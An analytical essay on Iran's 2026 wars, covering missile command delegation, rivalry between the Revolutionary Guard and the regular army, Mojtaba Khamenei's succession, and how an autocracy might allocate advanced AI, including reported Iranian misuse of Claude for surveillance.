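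Mohan adds that each provincial command has its own missiles and drones and permission to use them under general instructions. It is less clear whether this includes the missiles that can reach Israel. The provincial corps are part of the Guard's Ground Forces, while the chart of Iran's command structure in *Annex B* puts the strategic missiles under a separate missile command within the Aerospace Force. A provincial commander might therefore be free to organise an ambush or fire a short-range rocket but have no say over a Khorramshahr missile in a nearby tunnel.

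There is separate evidence that Iran prepared its missile units to work alone, but it does not show pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates the right to decide when to fire. A document described by Iran International (2026) contains profiles of launch-related sites and the routes to them. It also records whether a unit can arrange to use a property with its owner or might have to occupy it in an emergency. This information would help a crew that had lost contact with headquarters, but it would be just as useful to a crew receiving orders every hour.

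The best evidence for pre-delegation comes from Iranian officials. On 1 March, after an attack on Oman, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice". He said Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026). Oman had just been mediating between Iran and the United States, so Araghchi had a strong motive to blame an isolated unit, whether or not one was responsible.

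### President Pezeshkian's apology

On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised on television to the neighbouring countries that Iran had attacked. As president he did not command the missiles, but he was then one of three men on the council temporarily carrying out the dead Leader's duties. He said the council had told the armed forces to stop attacking neighbours unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. According to *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026), he explained that the forces had until then been operating under a kind of "fire at will" authority.

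Hours after the speech, the Guard announced that it had struck an American air combat centre at Al Dhafra in the UAE, according to To Vima's *Iran Apologises to Gulf States as War Escalates Regionwide* (2026). The UAE reported intercepting 15 ballistic missiles and 119 drones that day. The armed forces' spokesman, Abolfazl Shekarchi, said that Iran had hit only countries that had made space for America to attack Iran, according to OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). Since several Gulf states host American bases, his version of the rule allowed the Guard to keep attacking them much as before.

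A hardliner close to the Leader's office told Reuters that the speech also angered many in the Guard (relayed by Mothership, *Iran's president's apology to Gulf countries sparks backlash from hardliners internally*, 2026). By the next day Pezeshkian had retreated from his conciliatory remarks (The New Arab, *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*, 2026). Araghchi blamed Donald Trump, who had responded to the apology by claiming that Iran had surrendered. Araghchi said the claim almost immediately ended Pezeshkian's attempt to calm things down (The National, *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, 2026).

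### Were the missile crews really acting alone?

Missile crews may have fired at the Gulf states because they had lost contact with Tehran, because their commanders had planned the attacks in advance, or because someone was still ordering them to. The evidence suggests that the reason changed during the war.

Advance planning best explains the first days of Iran's attacks. Iran hit the UAE, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) takes as a sign of a prepared regional operation. Isolated crews making their own decisions would be unlikely to attack four countries at almost the same time. Kasapoğlu goes further and sees the continuing long-range attacks as a sign that command had survived. But he also lists authority given in advance among the requirements for missile operations, so crews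 following a plan could produce the same pattern without direction from Tehran.

Iran's faster response in 2026 is some evidence that the Guard had given missile crews authority to launch in advance. Iran took most of a day to respond after Hajizadeh's death in 2025, but responded almost at once after Khamenei's death in 2026. The Guard may have decided after the first war that crews should no longer wait for an order. However, it had also had eight months to disperse and ready its launchers, which could explain the faster response even if crews still needed permission.

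Later, some units probably did act without the government's approval. Mohan cites strikes that reportedly reached Turkish and Omani territory, and Araghchi attributed them to units that Tehran could not reach directly. Israeli strikes made it difficult to command from a fixed headquarters. By the start of April, Iranian commanders had moved into mobile command posts, according to an Israeli military statement reported by Iran International.

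But a general loss of control doesn't explain the attack on Al Dhafra. The Guard announced the attack publicly, so its leaders evidently knew about it and approved, at least afterwards. The dispute on 7 March therefore seems to have arisen more because the Guard didn't intend to follow the president's order than because he couldn't contact the missile crews.

The ceasefire a month later is the best test of whether anyone could stop the crews. FDD's Long War Journal counts 17 missiles fired at the UAE in the hours after the announcement on 8 April, then no ballistic missile attacks until 4 May. Some units may have received the order late, or the Guard may have wanted to fire last. Either way, crews with working missiles held their fire for nearly four weeks, so somebody had enough control to stop them. Most of the attacks in May and June followed particular American strikes, which also suggests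 that someone was deciding centrally when to fire.

Pre-delegation probably helped Iran in the first days, when its leaders were dead or in hiding. It also had drawbacks. Mohan quotes an analyst who saw a shift "from coordinated salvos to sporadic launches", and a few missiles fired at a time are easier to intercept than a large salvo. The attacks on Oman and Turkey also risked giving Iran more enemies, as Connell's warning had implied.

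### What did the Artesh do?

The two wars tested the Artesh much less than the Guard. Neither brought the large ground invasion that the Artesh's border brigades are meant to stop. The Artesh launched drones in both wars, but its old aircraft had little chance against Israeli and American fighters.

The Artesh's most important job was air defence, and Iran's air defences failed badly. According to FPRI, Israel claimed full control of the air after a few days in June 2025, although Iran had spent two decades improving its defences and had bought four batteries of Russian S-300 missiles. The Artesh runs most of these defences, so much of the failure was its own, but no public evidence shows how well it shared information with the Guard's air defence units during the war. Even a perfectly united network might have failed against an air force as advanced as Israel's.

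The failure of air defence also hurt the Guard. Israeli aircraft could wait over the tunnel entrances because nobody was shooting them down. The missiles were meant to make up for Iran's weak air force, but launching them in large numbers required some protection from air attack, and for that the Guard depended on the poorer regular army, its rival.

On 1 March, Kasapoğlu advised analysts to watch for defiance in Artesh units or a split between them and the Guard. No such split became visible, but the leadership may still have worried about one. *Opposition activists* (Hussein, 2026), an Arabic-language report for the broadcaster Alhurra, relays claims by Iranian dissidents that a restructuring of the armed forces has replaced dozens of officers with former Guard members. The dissidents oppose the regime, and nobody has confirmed their account. If it is accurate, the leadership still had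 little trust in the Artesh's officers after they had served loyally through two wars.

### Would a single military have done better?

A single military would probably have defended Iran's airspace somewhat better. It could have put every radar and missile battery under one headquarters, trained the crews together and given them all the same radar picture. It would also have saved money, since Iran pays for two navies, two ground forces and two sets of staff officers.

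Merging the Guard with the Artesh probably would not have changed the result of either war. Iran could not have spent the savings on a modern air force while sanctions kept most sellers away. Israel would still have had better aircraft and excellent intelligence about where Iranian commanders were. The missile force, which did most of the fighting, already belonged almost entirely to the Guard, so a merger would have done little for it.

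The division may even have helped Iran by making it safer to decentralise command of its missiles. A ruler who fears his officers can't safely let them fire missiles on their own judgement. Mohan argues that Iran's decentralisation is thinkable in large part because the country has an ideological force created to protect the political system. If Iran had had only an army that its leaders distrusted, they would probably have kept command in Tehran, as Saddam kept it in Baghdad, and the strikes of 28 February might have disabled that command.

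Saddam Hussein's Iraq is an imperfect comparison, though. Saddam also had a parallel force, the Republican Guard, but he still kept command to himself, so counterbalancing doesn't automatically lead to delegation. His army also faced tanks driving towards the capital, which is a harder test than an air campaign. And a regime that trusted its only army could have delegated authority to that army's missile crews just as easily.

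Iran's leaders have responded to the wars by reorganising the top of the command structure. In August 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei told Ali Abdollahi, the new chief of the General Staff, to finish merging the staff with the wartime Khatam ol Anbia headquarters, according to Hussein. The same month the Artesh's commander, Amir Hatami, called for closer coordination with the Guard, as reported in Press TV's *Iran's army chief urges enhanced coordination in armed forces for stronger deterrence* (2026). He was congratulating newly appointed commanders, and officers say such things on ceremonial occasions. The merger would address a real weakness by removing one of the layers between the Leader and the two forces, but the Guard and the Artesh themselves remain separate.

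## Could the Supreme Leader control the force that guarded him?

Ali Khamenei could control the Guard, as far as outsiders can tell, but he secured much of its obedience by giving it money and influence that made it harder to control. His son Mojtaba started from a weaker position. Guard commanders reportedly threatened some of the clerics who chose him in March 2026, and by late April he seemed mostly to be approving decisions his generals had made. He appears to have gained some authority since August, though nobody outside a small circle knows how much.

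The Guard kept the regime in power through all of this, and nobody staged a coup. Its missiles probably had little to do with the choice of a Leader, but they give its commanders influence over when Iran fights.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler faces a guardianship dilemma because soldiers who are good enough to defeat his enemies can also defeat him. The political scientist Jack Paine, in *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, describes two kinds of army that a dictator can build. One is personally loyal to him and unlikely to turn on him. The other is professional and better at putting down threats from outside the regime. On the standard view, a dictator prefers the loyal army until a strong threat forces him to accept the professional one, along with a higher risk of a coup.

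*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that this view overlooks what happens after a coup. Officers who overthrow a ruler must then defeat the foreign army or rebels he was facing, so a stronger enemy should make them more loyal.

A version much simpler than their model shows why. Let p be the chance that a coup succeeds, V what the officers gain if they rule, and W the value of the positions they already hold. Let r be the chance that the state survives its enemy if they stay loyal, and q the chance that it survives after a coup. If the officers get nothing when the coup fails or the enemy wins, they do better to attempt a coup when

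p × q × V > r × W

Suppose ruling is worth 10 to the officers, their present positions are worth 4, and a coup has a 50 percent chance of success. In peacetime no foreign enemy threatens the state, so it survives with or without a coup, and q and r are both 1. A coup is worth 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5, which is more than 4, so the officers attempt it. Now suppose a foreign enemy attacks. The state has an 80 percent chance of surviving with a united army, but only a 40 percent chance after a coup. The coup is now worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 and loyalty is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the officers stay loyal.

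This ruler could keep his officers loyal in wartime with positions worth just over 2.5, but in peacetime he would have to offer more than 5. If he thinks the enemy is dangerous and his officers think it isn't, he will offer them too little. This is roughly why McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, makes soldiers disloyal. They also cite two studies which found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises.

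Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also betray a ruler without attempting a coup, by standing aside and letting an uprising win. A competent army may be tempted to do this because it often survives a change of regime intact. Paine argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, and that such an army will fight for the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens the regime's entire elite.

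The Shah's army stood aside in February 1979, and the new government executed some of its generals. The generals seem to have misjudged how radical the movement was, a mistake Guard officers would be less likely to make. In the protests of December 2025 and January 2026, the regime killed tens of thousands of people in a few days, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026). Commanders who took part in the killings could expect trials, or worse, from any government the protesters brought to power.

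So the Guard is unlikely to stand aside, and it has had good reason not to attempt a coup while Israel and the United States are attacking. But a force that could win a coup may not need to attempt one, because a ruler who knows what it could do may keep giving it more until its officers have no reason to rebel. These concessions raise W in the formula. The ruler keeps his office but becomes less and less able to refuse his guards anything.

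A regime can share power in this way and still be stable. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last a very long time. They propose that this is because leaders share power with military commanders, and that the two sides trust each other's promises because they have fought together. Iran fits this only loosely, since Khomeini founded the Guard after the revolution had won, but the eight-year war with Iraq may have created similar ties. Mojtaba Khamenei served briefly in a Guard battalion in that war, and he has been close ever since to Hossein Taeb, a cleric from the same battalion who became one of the Guard's most powerful figures.

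### How Ali Khamenei kept the Guard in check

Khamenei controlled the Guard most directly by choosing and moving its commanders. Mohsen Rezaei, who led it from 1981 to 1997, had a strained relationship with him. Khamenei afterward let Rezaei hold a series of policy jobs but kept him away from the most important decisions, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Rezaei ran for president several times, and Khamenei always seemed to prefer someone else. In 2019 Khamenei moved Mohammad Ali Jafari, who had commanded the Guard for 12 years, to a headquarters that produces propaganda. In 2022 he dismissed Taeb as the Guard's intelligence chief, after a plot against Israelis in Turkey had failed and Israel had killed several prominent Iranians. There is no public sign that any of the three resisted.

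Khamenei didn't change commanders often. The Guard had only three between 1981 and 2019, and Amir Ali Hajizadeh ran the Aerospace Force for almost 16 years until Israel killed him. If Khamenei had thought control of the missiles made a general dangerous to him, he would have had most reason to change the head of the Aerospace Force regularly. He probably trusted Hajizadeh, who had worked with missiles since 1984, and a missile commander isn't well placed to arrest a Leader.

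Like the Artesh, the Guard had clerical representatives and counter-intelligence officers in its ranks who didn't answer to its commander. But its counter-intelligence organisation had developed "an organisational and political life of its own", according to the Government of Canada's *The evolving role and limitations of Iran's security apparatus*, which describes the system around the time of the 2015 nuclear deal. The counter-intelligence organisation may therefore not always have obeyed the Leader.

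Clerics are better at detecting a commander's doubts about clerical rule than his ambition. A commander who sincerely believes in clerical rule, but also thinks the Guard should make the big decisions, could pass every ideological test they set him.

Rival intelligence services gave Khamenei another way to learn what the Guard was doing. When the state created its intelligence ministry in 1984, the Guard had to hand over the best people from its own intelligence unit, and the two organisations have been hostile ever since. By law the minister must be a cleric, which ties the ministry to the clergy. In 2009, Khamenei set up the Guard's Intelligence Organization under Taeb to deal with domestic opposition. This helped him control protests, but it weakened the ministry's check on the Guard and so his own control over it.

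He made a similar trade with money. In the Washington Examiner's *How Iran transformed from an Islamic Republic to a military dictatorship*, Ali Alfoneh, who studies the Guard, says Khamenei let it bypass the national oil company's monopoly and export oil itself. Those exports became one of its main sources of income. Deutsche Welle's *Iran: From clerical rule to military capture* (2026) cites estimates that companies affiliated with the Guard command about half of Iran's oil wealth. Rich commanders have a lot to lose if the regime falls, which should keep them loyal to it. But the same wealth made the Guard less dependent on the Leader personally, because he can cut a budget much more easily than he can take over a network of front companies and tankers.

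Khamenei also had his own money. His household controlled Setad, a conglomerate with dozens of companies and a great deal of property. It also ran a large office, which the Middle East Forum's *A Quiet Coup in Iran?* describes as a disciplined parallel government. The office had about 4,000 staff and another 40,000 agents spread through the government, according to 2026 estimates in GIS Reports' *Inside Iran’s fragmented decision-making structure*. It may have been his most important means of control, because it let him check each service's reports against those of the others. Mojtaba was already a powerful figure there.

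The Guard did obey some decisions that many of its officers probably disliked. It accepted Khamenei's decision to negotiate over the nuclear programme in 2013, the deal that followed in 2015, and his limit on missile range. It was much less respectful of everyone else. In 1999, 24 Guard officers wrote to President Mohammad Khatami and threatened to act on their own if he didn't crush student protests. They included Jafari and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, then the head of the Guard's air force. The letter didn't harm their careers. Ghalibaf took charge of the national police the next year, and Jafari became commander of the Guard in 2007.

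Khamenei therefore stopped the Guard from acting against him, but he didn't keep it out of politics, and he may not have wanted to. By April 2024, the New Lines Institute (2024) was calling the Guard the most powerful institution in the country and said it had gained that power at the expense of the clergy. Khamenei stayed in office for almost two more years, so the wars sped up a change that had started well before them.

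### The choice of Mojtaba Khamenei

The strike that killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026 also destroyed his office and killed some of the people who ran it. It wounded Mojtaba and killed his wife and son. The Guard had also lost its commander, but with a deputy ready to take over and tens of thousands of armed men, it had much more to fall back on than the Leader's office did.

The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics whom Iranians elect every eight years from an approved list, chooses a new Leader. On 3 March Israeli aircraft destroyed the building where the Assembly would normally have met, according to Phenomenal World's *War and Succession* (2026). Participants say they still reached a quorum, but it is unclear who took part or what kind of discussion they had. On 8 March the Assembly announced that it had chosen Mojtaba unanimously.

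He was an awkward choice. He was 56 and had never held a government post, and few Iranians had heard him speak. Khomeini had denounced monarchy and resisted the idea of his own son succeeding him. The New York Times reported that Ali Khamenei had left a written will rejecting hereditary succession, and that Ali Larijani, then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had tried to bring in a candidate with broader appeal. Larijani was assassinated on 16 March.

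The Institute for the Study of War names four men who reportedly pressed Assembly members to choose Mojtaba: Ahmad Vahidi, who had just taken command of the Guard, Taeb, Jafari and Ghalibaf. They reportedly threatened some members and their families. *Guards consolidating power in Mojtaba Khamenei's Iran* (Williams, 2026) quotes the Geneva researcher Farzan Sabet on reports that the Guard's Intelligence Organization ran a campaign to intimidate hesitant members. These accounts agree, but they aren't fully independent. The institute relies on two news reports, from the New York Times and IranWire, and the other accounts may well go back to the same sources.

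Mojtaba might have won without threats. Phenomenal World argues that the war changed what the clerics were looking for. They were very unlikely to pick Hassan Rouhani, the former president who had negotiated with the West, while Western bombs were falling. Mojtaba's wound and the deaths in his family made him a symbol of martyrdom, which matters a great deal in Shia politics. People who profited from Setad also wanted someone who would leave its management alone. If the threats were real, they suggest that Guard commanders weren't confident he would win without them.

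They also suggest that the commanders needed the clerics' vote. Vahidi and his colleagues had the force to rule openly, yet they still worked to get a cleric into the office. GIS Reports offers a good explanation. Perhaps 20 to 40 percent of Iranians still support the regime, and they would see an open military takeover as a betrayal of the revolution. The Guard needs a Supreme Leader to make its orders legitimate, so it can't humiliate him too visibly without damaging its own position. This gives even a weak Leader some bargaining power.

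### Vahidi's rise and the absent Leader

Vahidi became commander of the Guard on 1 March, a week before Iran had a new Supreme Leader. He had been deputy commander only since December, but he had run the Guard's intelligence service in the 1980s, become the first commander of the Quds Force in 1988, and later served as defence minister and interior minister. Interpol has sought his arrest since 2007 over the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Argentina. In mid-March his appointment still wasn't official, possibly because both of his predecessors had died in Israeli or American strikes. Mojtaba confirmed it only in August.

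Reuters' *Iran’s Guards seize wartime power, blunting Supreme Leader’s role*, published in late April, gave the most detailed early account of the two men's relationship. Three people familiar with internal deliberations said that Mojtaba mainly legitimised decisions made by his generals and issued few orders. The decisions came from a small group in the Supreme National Security Council, the Leader's office and the Guard. Pakistani and Iranian sources called Vahidi the central figure on the Iranian side, including on the night the ceasefire was announced. Mojtaba was severely injured and communicated through Guard aides or limited audio links.

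Abdolreza Davari, a politician who knows Mojtaba, similarly told the New York Times that the Leader was like the manager of a board of directors, with the generals as its members (quoted in Heiran-Nia, 2026, *Iran's Post-Conflict Political Structure*). A Pakistani official told Reuters that Iran sometimes took two or three days to answer a message during the peace talks, and that nobody seemed to be in sole charge. Both observations fit rule by a board, but they would also fit a Leader who made the decisions himself and had to send them by courier from a hiding place.

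Mojtaba depends on Guard aides to reach the outside world, so they can influence him without disobeying him. GIS Reports adds that Vahidi is believed to be the only senior leader who can meet him. If so, Vahidi can choose what the Leader hears and tell everyone else what the Leader supposedly wants. Ali Khamenei's office had protected him against this by giving him many sources of information.

The Guard has several factions, though, and doesn't simply follow one man. RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0* reports doubts about whether Vahidi has the standing to unite them. Arash Azizi, a lecturer at Yale, told Williams that the Guard isn't a centralised body and so can't really control the country as one organisation. In his view, networks of Guard officers control much of Iran's economic and military power, and anyone who wanted to take it from them would have to win over some of them. A divided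 Guard is easier for a Leader to manage, provided he can talk to more than one faction.

### Is Mojtaba Khamenei taking control?

Iranian officials reject claims that the Leader is weak or the leadership divided. The head of protocol in the Leader's office said on 8 May that he was "in complete health". Before Reuters published its account, officials had denied that they disagreed over the talks with the United States. In August PressTV's *IRGC vows to fulfill Leader's demands, serve as model of resistance* (2026) reported that Vahidi had promised to spare no effort in carrying out the Leader's wishes. A general who dominated the Leader would have made the same promise, so it is poor evidence either way.

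The American view is more useful because it contradicts what many outside analysts were saying at the time. According to RFE/RL, American intelligence believed that Mojtaba had a prominent role in war strategy and the peace talks. In June, Stephen N R reported in *Iran's invisible leader* that President Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also thought he was taking a bigger part. Both men had a reason to say so, since a deal with Iran is worth more if somebody in Tehran can make the Guard keep it.

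Mojtaba's continued absence makes all of this hard to check. By early June he had issued about a dozen written messages but had not appeared in public. In July he missed his father's funeral, a week of processions that Bezhan's *What Mojtaba Khamenei’s Absence From Father’s Funeral Reveals About New Islamic Republic* calls extravagant. The organisers of a related ceremony in Qom displayed a huge image of him that was probably AI-generated.

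The best evidence that Mojtaba has some power of his own comes from his appointments in August. In *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, Sharifi counts six military appointments within 48 hours. Mojtaba put Taeb, whom his father had dismissed, in charge of the Basij. He also made Rezaei, whom his father had kept at a distance, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and his own representative on it. Both men owe their return to Mojtaba, which may make them more loyal to him than officers who rose under his father. Quinlivan described the same use of special loyalties in Arab regimes.

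But Taeb also reportedly helped to put Mojtaba in office, so his new post could be a reward that the Leader was unable to refuse. The Institute for the Study of War takes roughly this view, saying that Mojtaba "returned the favor". Rezaei's case is just as ambiguous. He replaced Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr as the council's secretary, which looks like a defeat for Vahidi because Heiran-Nia cites reports that Vahidi had arranged Zolghadr's appointment in March. But GIS Reports describes Rezaei as Vahidi's closest mentor. If so, Vahidi may have welcomed the change.

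Mojtaba may also have disagreed with a policy that others had agreed to. According to Pourostad's *Iran's Security Reshuffle Exposes Rift Dating Back To Cease-Fire Deal*, Iran's factions took Rezaei's appointment as proof that the Leader had never fully supported the Islamabad memorandum, an agreement with the United States. If they were right, he had either failed to block the memorandum or decided not to try, though by August he could at least change who spoke for him.

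By December the change seemed to have gone further. *Tehran Games*, an essay published on 5 December by the International Crisis Group analyst Hamidreza Azizi (2026), concludes that Mojtaba is consolidating power and that Rezaei has in effect become his representative on war and peace. On 30 November Rezaei appeared on CNN in his Guard uniform and said that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade. The Leader still hadn't appeared in public and was also avoiding audio and video broadcasts.

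Analysts disagree about what to call this. Damon Golriz, a researcher in The Hague, told Deutsche Welle in June that Mojtaba was "a purely decorative figure", but also that real power lay with Mojtaba and a network of military and security men. Both statements could be true if Mojtaba's influence comes mostly from his place in that network, through old friendships and his years in his father's office, and much less from his sacred post. Faraj Sarkohi, another analyst in the article, doesn't think Iran has become a pure military dictatorship, because the system still rests on clerical rule.

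A clearer test would be an order that the Guard's commanders resented but obeyed, as they obeyed Ali Khamenei's limit on missile range. Dismissing Vahidi against his will would be stronger evidence still. Neither has happened in public. It is also early to judge, because, as Heiran-Nia points out, Ali Khamenei needed years to establish his authority after 1989. He took that long even though he had already been president for eight years and could meet whomever he liked.

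If the war ended, Mojtaba could appear in public and talk to people without going through Guard aides. But by McMahon and Slantchev's argument, his officers would lose one of their best reasons to be loyal, so he might have to offer them more than he does now.

### Did any Artesh unit move against the government?

There seems to be no public report of an Artesh unit moving against the government in 2026, during the eight days without a Leader or afterwards. Reuters saw no sign of fracture nearly nine weeks into the war. In July, a Jerusalem Post opinion article, *Will Iran's armed forces stay loyal if defection is the safer option?*, still treated defection as a future possibility. Iran could have hidden a small mutiny, especially in wartime, but a unit marching on Tehran would have been hard to hide.

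An ambitious Artesh general will rarely get a better opportunity than those eight days, when the Leader was dead, the Guard had lost its commander, and its missile force was under heavy attack. The lack of a coup does not show that the Guard's presence deterred one. De Bruin found no general sign that rival forces reduce coup attempts, and there are other good explanations. Officers who seized Tehran would have had to fight the Guard while Israeli and American aircraft bombed them both. Artesh officers may also have been loyal, or angry about the attack on their country.

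The Artesh never had much chance to betray the regime in Paine's other way, by standing aside during an uprising. It has no role in domestic security, so the government didn't depend on its soldiers to fire on the protesters in January. This long-standing arrangement avoids the risk that conscripts would refuse such an order.

Money could change this. According to GIS Reports, the regime may be able to shield full-time members of the Guard and the Basij from the American blockade, but not 350,000 Artesh soldiers and their families. If that is right, the Artesh will become poorer while the Guard stays comfortable, which could cause the kind of resentment Montazeri warned Khomeini about in 1985.

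### How much did the missiles matter?

The Guard did what Khomeini created it to do when it kept the Islamic Republic in power after an enemy killed its Leader and helped to produce a successor within eight days. In doing so, it may have weakened the office it was meant to protect. The Middle East Forum asks whether this was a quiet coup. It doesn't fit the usual definition, because foreign aircraft killed the old Leader and the constitutional body chose the new one. Rome's Praetorians are again a useful comparison, because they also installed emperors. In AD 41, after some of them murdered Caligula, others found his uncle Claudius in the palace and proclaimed him emperor.

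Missiles are only one of the Guard's sources of power, and they probably weren't the one that mattered most in March.

| Source of power | Role in choosing Mojtaba | Role since then |
|---|---|---|
| Armed men and intelligence officers in Tehran | Could find and threaten Assembly members | Control much of the access to the Leader |
| Wartime emergency | Disrupted the Assembly and ruled out conciliatory candidates | Keeps the Leader in hiding and generals at the centre of government |
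| Money | No known direct role | Helps the Guard to look after its own men during the blockade |
| Missiles | No known direct role | Let the Guard continue attacks that civilians have promised to stop |

The emergency best explains why the balance changed when it did. The Guard had held missiles since 1984, had kept armed men in Tehran for even longer, and had been rich for years, yet Ali Khamenei could still dismiss its senior officers. Then, on 28 February, he died, his office was left in ruins, and his successor had to hide. The Guard's existing strengths help explain why it, rather than the Artesh or the clergy, gained from this.

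The missiles' record also suggests that they were not the main source of the Guard's political power. In June 2025 Israel and its allies neutralised most of the missiles and drones that Iran fired, and FPRI's *Humiliation and Transformation* (2025) called the war a humiliating defeat. In the first days of March 2026 Iran's rate of fire fell sharply again. Yet the Guard's influence grew after the first setback and during the second. A few men who know where a cleric lives can threaten his family just as effectively when the missile launchers are buried in their tunnels.

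Missiles matter more in questions of war and peace. When President Pezeshkian promised Iran's neighbours in March that the attacks would stop, the Guard kept firing and he had to back down. Foreign governments learned that they couldn't rely on a promise from Tehran without the Guard's consent, and they had good reason to treat Vahidi as the man who could deliver a ceasefire. The Guard's navy can also close the Strait of Hormuz with mines and fast boats, and according to GIS Reports, the Guard believes that keeping the strait closed gives it a very large advantage over the United States.

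If the Artesh had held the missiles in 2026, the Guard would still have had the Basij, the intelligence officers and the Leader's bodyguards, and Mojtaba would probably still have become Supreme Leader. But Vahidi would have needed an Artesh general's agreement to fire a ballistic missile at Israel. The Artesh would also have had a much stronger claim to a place among the men who now run the war.

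## Which body would an autocracy entrust with advanced AI?

An autocrat would probably give AI for surveillance and weapons to his most committed security force and leave most other AI to civilians. Iran seems to be doing roughly this. But a guard force with very capable AI could threaten its ruler more than a guard force with missiles can, because AI could do work that plotters now need other people to do. A ruler who saw this danger would want to keep the most powerful systems in his own office, though he might struggle to run them there.

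No AI system yet helps to decide who rules Iran, so this is a forecast by analogy from a single case.

### Who controls AI in Iran?

Civilian bodies set Iran's official AI policy, and they have been fighting over it. In June 2024 the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which makes policy on education and culture, approved a National AI Organization under the president, according to *Control Over Innovation* (2025) by Filterwatch, a group that monitors internet controls in Iran. The organization opened the following month, according to Recorded Future, an American security company. On 13 May 2025 the government effectively shelved it and gave its work to a headquarters under the vice-president for science. Four days later parliament backed the outline of a bill to revive it.

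Avi Davidi wrote on a Times of Israel blog that parliament approved the revived organization late that year. But Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, has called his own office the main authority for drafting and approving AI strategy, according to the official CISTC news page *Vice President: Iran's artificial intelligence policy led by science, technology office*.

The president appoints the organization's head. IMNA's *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision* lists the bodies that must help write the organization's statute: Afshin's office, the state's budget and personnel agencies, and the ministries of science, health, communications, labour and education. The list doesn't include the defence ministry, the Guard or the Artesh. This suggests that the organization is meant for hospitals, universities and industry,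 and has little say over how the armed forces use AI.

Civilians also run much of the computing power that outsiders know about. A data centre with GPUs, the chips that run most AI, began pilot operation at Pardis Technology Park in May 2025. Sharif University has had a high-performance computing centre since 2013. Private firms that the government trusts are building a national AI platform. One of them, Matin Zhinou Solutions, makes software that recognises faces and licence plates. The judiciary's Tenad system draws on more than 110 million past rulings to help judges find conflicting decisions.

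In April 2025 Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the country's investment in AI at less than $50 million, compared with about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia and $1.4 billion in the UAE.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the best view of AI inside Iran's security services. It describes the company's ban on 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units that used its model, Claude. One unit, which had offices across the provinces, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. Its products included a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

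Both units sent data to a central system called Arman. A person's file contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". Besides monitoring the regime's critics, the units vetted candidates for official posts.

Anthropic is highly confident that the units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, but doesn't name them. The description fits the Basij or another part of the Guard fairly well. The Guard is probably a major user of AI for surveillance, though this is an inference.

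Both militaries want AI in their weapons. Press TV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) claims that Iran uses AI in missile guidance, satellite imagery, coordinated drones and air defence. According to Davidi, the Guard's navy says it is adding AI to its missile and aviation systems, while the Artesh's ground forces now refuse to buy equipment that isn't "smart", a term that can cover almost anything with a microchip. State media and the forces have good reason to exaggerate.

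In October 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei called for more use of AI, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). At the end of that month he told senior commanders to strengthen military intelligence and use modern technology, the Egyptian news site Veto reported.

The same engineers may also work for several organizations. Anthropic found that an Iran-linked user was drawing on public data to compile handbooks for targeting American warships. The same account was designing parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers.

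### How much does Iran depend on foreign models?

Some Iranian security units needed outside help badly enough to use an American model, Claude, in a year when Iran was at war with America. The two units that fed Arman, a central state system, shared no code or staff, but both used Claude to fix the same problems in Arman. This suggests that the state had built the system without enough engineers to make it work well.

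A foreign supplier can cut such users off, as Anthropic did. Gaddafi had the same kind of power over Iran's first Scuds until the Guard's crews learned to operate them without the Libyans.

Open-weight models offer a faster way out. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, by Hamdi Malik, explains that their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model offline, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off.

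In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this didn't stop the platform because it ran on local models on the service's own premises. In northern Yemen, a cell that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

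Nobody outside Iran knows how much its agencies do with downloaded models. Anthropic can see misuse only of its own product, so its cases may make Iranian agencies look more dependent on AI run by outside companies than they usually are.

Running a model still takes chips and electricity. Sanctions bar Iran from the most advanced hardware, and Filterwatch cites a 2025 industry report that identifies power shortages as the main risk to Iran's place in the regional AI race. Iran is trying to produce its own AI chips in a project called Sahand. It also has cooperation agreements with China and Russia. Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Iran became a founding member of the China-hosted body in July 2026. Membership may bring Iran training and contacts, but it doesn't guarantee chips.

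For now, Iran has little need to decide who should own a leading AI laboratory, because each of its agencies can download or rent a model that someone else has trained.

### What would the missiles predict?

The usual explanation of why the Guard holds the missiles suggests that a ruler will give a decisive capability to the body that would lose the most if he fell, even if another body could run it better. Guard commanders would have much more to fear from a new regime than most Artesh officers, so on this view the Guard would get the most powerful AI, even if the best engineers worked in universities and private companies.

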